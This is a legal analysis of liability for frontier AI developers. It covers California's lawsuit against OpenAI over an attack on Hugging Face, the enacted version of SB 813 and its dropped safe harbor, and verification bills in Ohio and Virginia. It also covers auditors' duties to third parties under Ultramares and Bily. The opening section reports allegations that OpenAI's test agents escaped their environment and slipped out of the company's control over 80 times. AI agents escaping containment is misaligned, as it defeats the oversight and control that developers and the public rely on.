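These arguments already appear in the lawsuit California filed against OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the July attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, meaning a condition that endangers the community at large. Its caption doesn't list negligence among the legal grounds, so the case may never produce a ruling on due care itself, though it raises many of the same issues.

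The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment they could escape from, without proper oversight. It alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. It also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If that figure is accurate, OpenAI will find it hard to present the July attack as a freak event.

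In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and that it misled customers and the public with assurances about robust monitoring and secure test environments. The second allegation avoids the obstacle in *Wal-Mart v. Wright*, where the plaintiff couldn't use the store's manual to define ordinary care. Wal-Mart hadn't published that manual to reassure shoppers. A developer that advertises its precautions may have to answer for the advertisement even if the precautions went beyond what due care required.

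*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified.

That reply is close to an argument from custom, and *The T. J. Hooper* shows its limits. If every lab has trouble containing its agents, the trouble may be hard to avoid, which would help OpenAI, but the whole industry may also have been too slack. A court would want to know what better containment would have cost and whether any competitor had it.

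Pusateri also mentioned the independent reports that OpenAI has published since July. The best known is METR's investigation, but its agreed scope excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, so it is little use as evidence that they were adequate. A compliance audit in June that found no problems would have helped OpenAI answer the claim that it ignored its own policies, but one that found a gap in monitoring would have helped the state show that the company knew about the gap.

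The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. The allegations are untested, and OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the Attorney General's office.

Florida took a different approach when it sued OpenAI in June, treating ChatGPT as a defective product under product liability law (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*). Such claims can depend more on the product than on how carefully the company behaved, and Hurwitz and Lu find that states differ on how much conduct matters in them. An audit of procedures might carry less weight in these cases than in a negligence case.

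### How SB 813 lost its shield

The first version of California's SB 813 would have given developers much stronger protection than an ordinary court would. According to the law firm Pillsbury, private bodies approved by the Attorney General would have certified AI models. A developer with a certificate would then have had an *affirmative defence* to claims for personal injury or property damage, unless it had caused the harm through intentional misconduct. An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the claimant proves everything else. In Birch's case, the jury might never have considered whether the threshold was reasonable.

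That version stalled in 2025. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported in October that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, planned to bring it back with a different kind of legal protection. By January 2026 the Senate analysis listed no liability clause among the bill's provisions. Its cost estimate still mentioned a "rebuttable presumption", under which a court would have assumed one side was right until the other proved otherwise. But the estimate also used the 2025 draft's name for the certifying bodies, so it probably didn't reflect the amendments.

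According to the chaptered text on GovBuddy, the version of the Act that became law in September doesn't make a company immune from liability because it was audited. In a case about harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the Act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Failing to comply with such a standard doesn't by itself make a company liable under the Act.

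This adds little to section 16 of the Restatement, but it does make it harder for either side to keep an audit out of the trial altogether, which can hurt a developer as easily as help it. The wording covers any audit that someone performed, whether or not the developer passed. If an auditor told Birch in 2028 that its launch tool let unevaluated models through and Birch didn't fix it, the victims' lawyers could use the report as evidence against Birch.

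The clause may also not cover audits against a developer's own plan. It applies to audits under a standard identified under the Act, and the working groups that will help identify standards have only just received their mandate. An audit based only on Birch's own plan would be hard to fit under the clause, though a judge could still admit the report under the ordinary rules of evidence.

### What other states would protect

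Bills elsewhere differ mainly on whether verification buys any protection. The table compares them with an Ohio cybersecurity law from 2018.

| Law or bill | Protection for the company | What the company must meet |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813, enacted | None; the audit is relevant evidence | A standard identified under the Act |
| Ohio HB 628, as introduced | Rebuttable presumption against liability | Requirements of a licensed verification organization |
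| Virginia SB 384, as introduced | None | Requirements of a licensed verification organization |
| Ohio cybersecurity law | Affirmative defence to tort claims over data breaches | A recognised outside framework |

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628* is the most generous of the AI bills. Its presumption applies if, when the injury happened, a licensed organization had verified the model for the kind of risk that caused it. To overcome the presumption, a victim would have to prove that the injury was caused by certain kinds of misconduct, such as recklessness, misleading the verifier, hiding newly discovered risks, or failing to make corrections the verifier had prescribed. The proof would have to be clear and convincing, a higher standard than usual in civil cases.

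The list doesn't include ordinary carelessness or a verifier's overly lax criteria. If Birch told its verifier the truth and did everything the verifier asked, the victims would probably lose, even if the threshold was unreasonable. The verifier would lose its licence after a serious harm of the kind it was supposed to prevent, unless the state's attorney general gave it a chance to fix the problem. That is a real penalty, but it wouldn't compensate the victims.

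The Virginia General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 384* (2026) copies much of this design but leaves out the presumption. *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*, a handout among Minnesota House papers, treats "tort protection" as an option that a state could add to get more companies to take part.

Ohio's cybersecurity law comes closer to a model for safety plans, because companies write their own security programmes under it. If a company is sued over a data breach on the grounds that its security was unreasonable, it can defend itself by showing that it had a written programme, followed it, and reasonably conformed to a framework on the statute's list. The list includes NIST's cybersecurity framework, the ISO 27000 family and the Center for Internet Security's controls. The programme must also suit the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data. When one of the main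 frameworks changes, companies have a year to conform to the new version.

A firm wouldn't qualify for the defence by following a weak programme. If it let former employees keep their passwords for ten months, it would have to explain how that conformed to NIST. A similar law for frontier AI would be easy to draft, but its list of frameworks would be a problem, because NIST's AI framework and the EU Code let the developer set the biological threshold. Birch could conform to either and get the law's protection without changing its threshold.

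### Whether safe harbors are worth having

A *safe harbor* is a rule that protects companies from some liability if they meet set conditions. Supporters see it as the concession needed to get developers to accept outside scrutiny. Verification in these bills is voluntary, and a company that already faces lawsuits may hesitate to pay for a report that lists its faults. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, told Axios that certified companies would have to meet a heightened standard of care, resulting in "less risk than the industry standard". When California dropped the protection, the trade group TechNet complained that the remaining bill lacked "clear incentives".

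Another argument for a safe harbor is predictability. A jury that has just heard from the victims of an attack may find almost any earlier decision careless, and two juries may disagree about the same threshold. A developer that knew in advance what was enough might shift spending from lawyers to safeguards. A safe harbor could also protect ambitious plans if it shielded companies from liability when they met a sound outside minimum but missed a stricter promise of their own.

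The main drawback of a safe harbor is that courts could no longer find an industry's usual practice inadequate, as Hand did with the tugs. If verifiers and developers had all settled on a standard that lagged behind the danger, a victim could not challenge it in court. A company that qualified would also have less reason to go further. If a cheap new filter appeared a month after Birch's verification, Birch's lawyers would tell it to install the filter if there were no safe harbor, but with one they might tell it to wait until the verifier asked.

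People also disagree about how much fear of lawsuits restrains developers. It may do little to prevent the largest catastrophes. If Birch is worth $100 billion, it can lose at most that much, even if it causes $1 trillion of harm. A safeguard that cuts the chance of that harm by one percentage point saves the public an expected $10 billion but saves Birch at most $1 billion, so Birch might not install it if it cost $2 billion. A safe harbor would remove little deterrence in that case. It would remove more for harms the company could afford to pay for, which are also likely to be more common.

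The condition for protection therefore matters more than the protection's legal form. Protecting a company for following its own plan would be the worst choice, because it would reward Birch for the threshold it chose. Protecting a company for passing an adequacy assessment makes more sense if a public body has set the level of acceptable risk, and if victims can still win by showing that the company knew of a cheap precaution and ignored it. Until a public body sets that level, California's modest rule seems about right.

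### What auditors owe to people who rely on them

If a hospital relied on a careless audit of Birch, it might want to sue the auditor as well. American courts have been reluctant to allow this when the loss is only financial.

In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche* (1931), accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and supplied 32 copies, knowing that the company would show them to lenders. The importer was insolvent, and a lender that had relied on the certificate lost its money and sued. Judge Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, rejected the negligence claim because it would expose accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He left the fraud claim open because certifying something without genuinely believing it can be fraud.

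California's Supreme Court reached a somewhat more generous result in *Bily v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1992). Investors had relied on the auditor's clean opinions when they bought into Osborne Computer shortly before it collapsed. The court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care only to its client. Others can sue over a negligent misstatement only if they belong to a limited group whose transaction the auditor meant to influence, and it isn't enough that the auditor could have foreseen that they would read the report. The court reasoned that the client controls most of the information in an audit, and that investors can investigate for themselves or negotiate their own protection.

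These cases are hard to apply to a plan audit. Illinois requires the developer to publish a version of the report, so the auditor should expect strangers to read it. But the readers of a public report are also the clearest example of Cardozo's indeterminate class. The hospital would probably lose in New York. In California it would have to show that the auditor meant to influence purchases like its own, which would be easier if the report named hospitals among its intended users. The assumption that readers can protect themselves is weak here, since a hospital can't test Birch's model for biological risk.

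People with physical injuries may have a better chance, because *Ultramares* and *Bily* dealt with lost money. In *Hanberry v. Hearst Corp.* (1969), a woman slipped in new shoes that carried the *Good Housekeeping* seal. A California appeals court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligently endorsing the shoes, though it had neither made nor sold them. A victim of the attack would have a harder case than Hanberry, because he had probably never heard of the auditor. His lawyers might argue that Birch kept using an unsafe launch process because the auditor had carelessly told it the process worked.

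The threat of liability should make auditors check more carefully, but it could also shrink a very small pool of qualified firms. An auditor earning a few hundred thousand dollars can't insure itself against a catastrophe that costs billions. It can negotiate a cap on what it owes the developer, but their contract doesn't bind the victims.

An auditor's best protection is to say exactly what it checked. If it wrote that Birch's models were "reasonably safe", the victims' lawyers could attack that claim. If it wrote instead that Birch followed its plan, and that nobody had assessed the biological threshold, its statement would be true even if the threshold was far too high. The victims would then have no false statement to sue the auditor over, and would have to prove their case against Birch.
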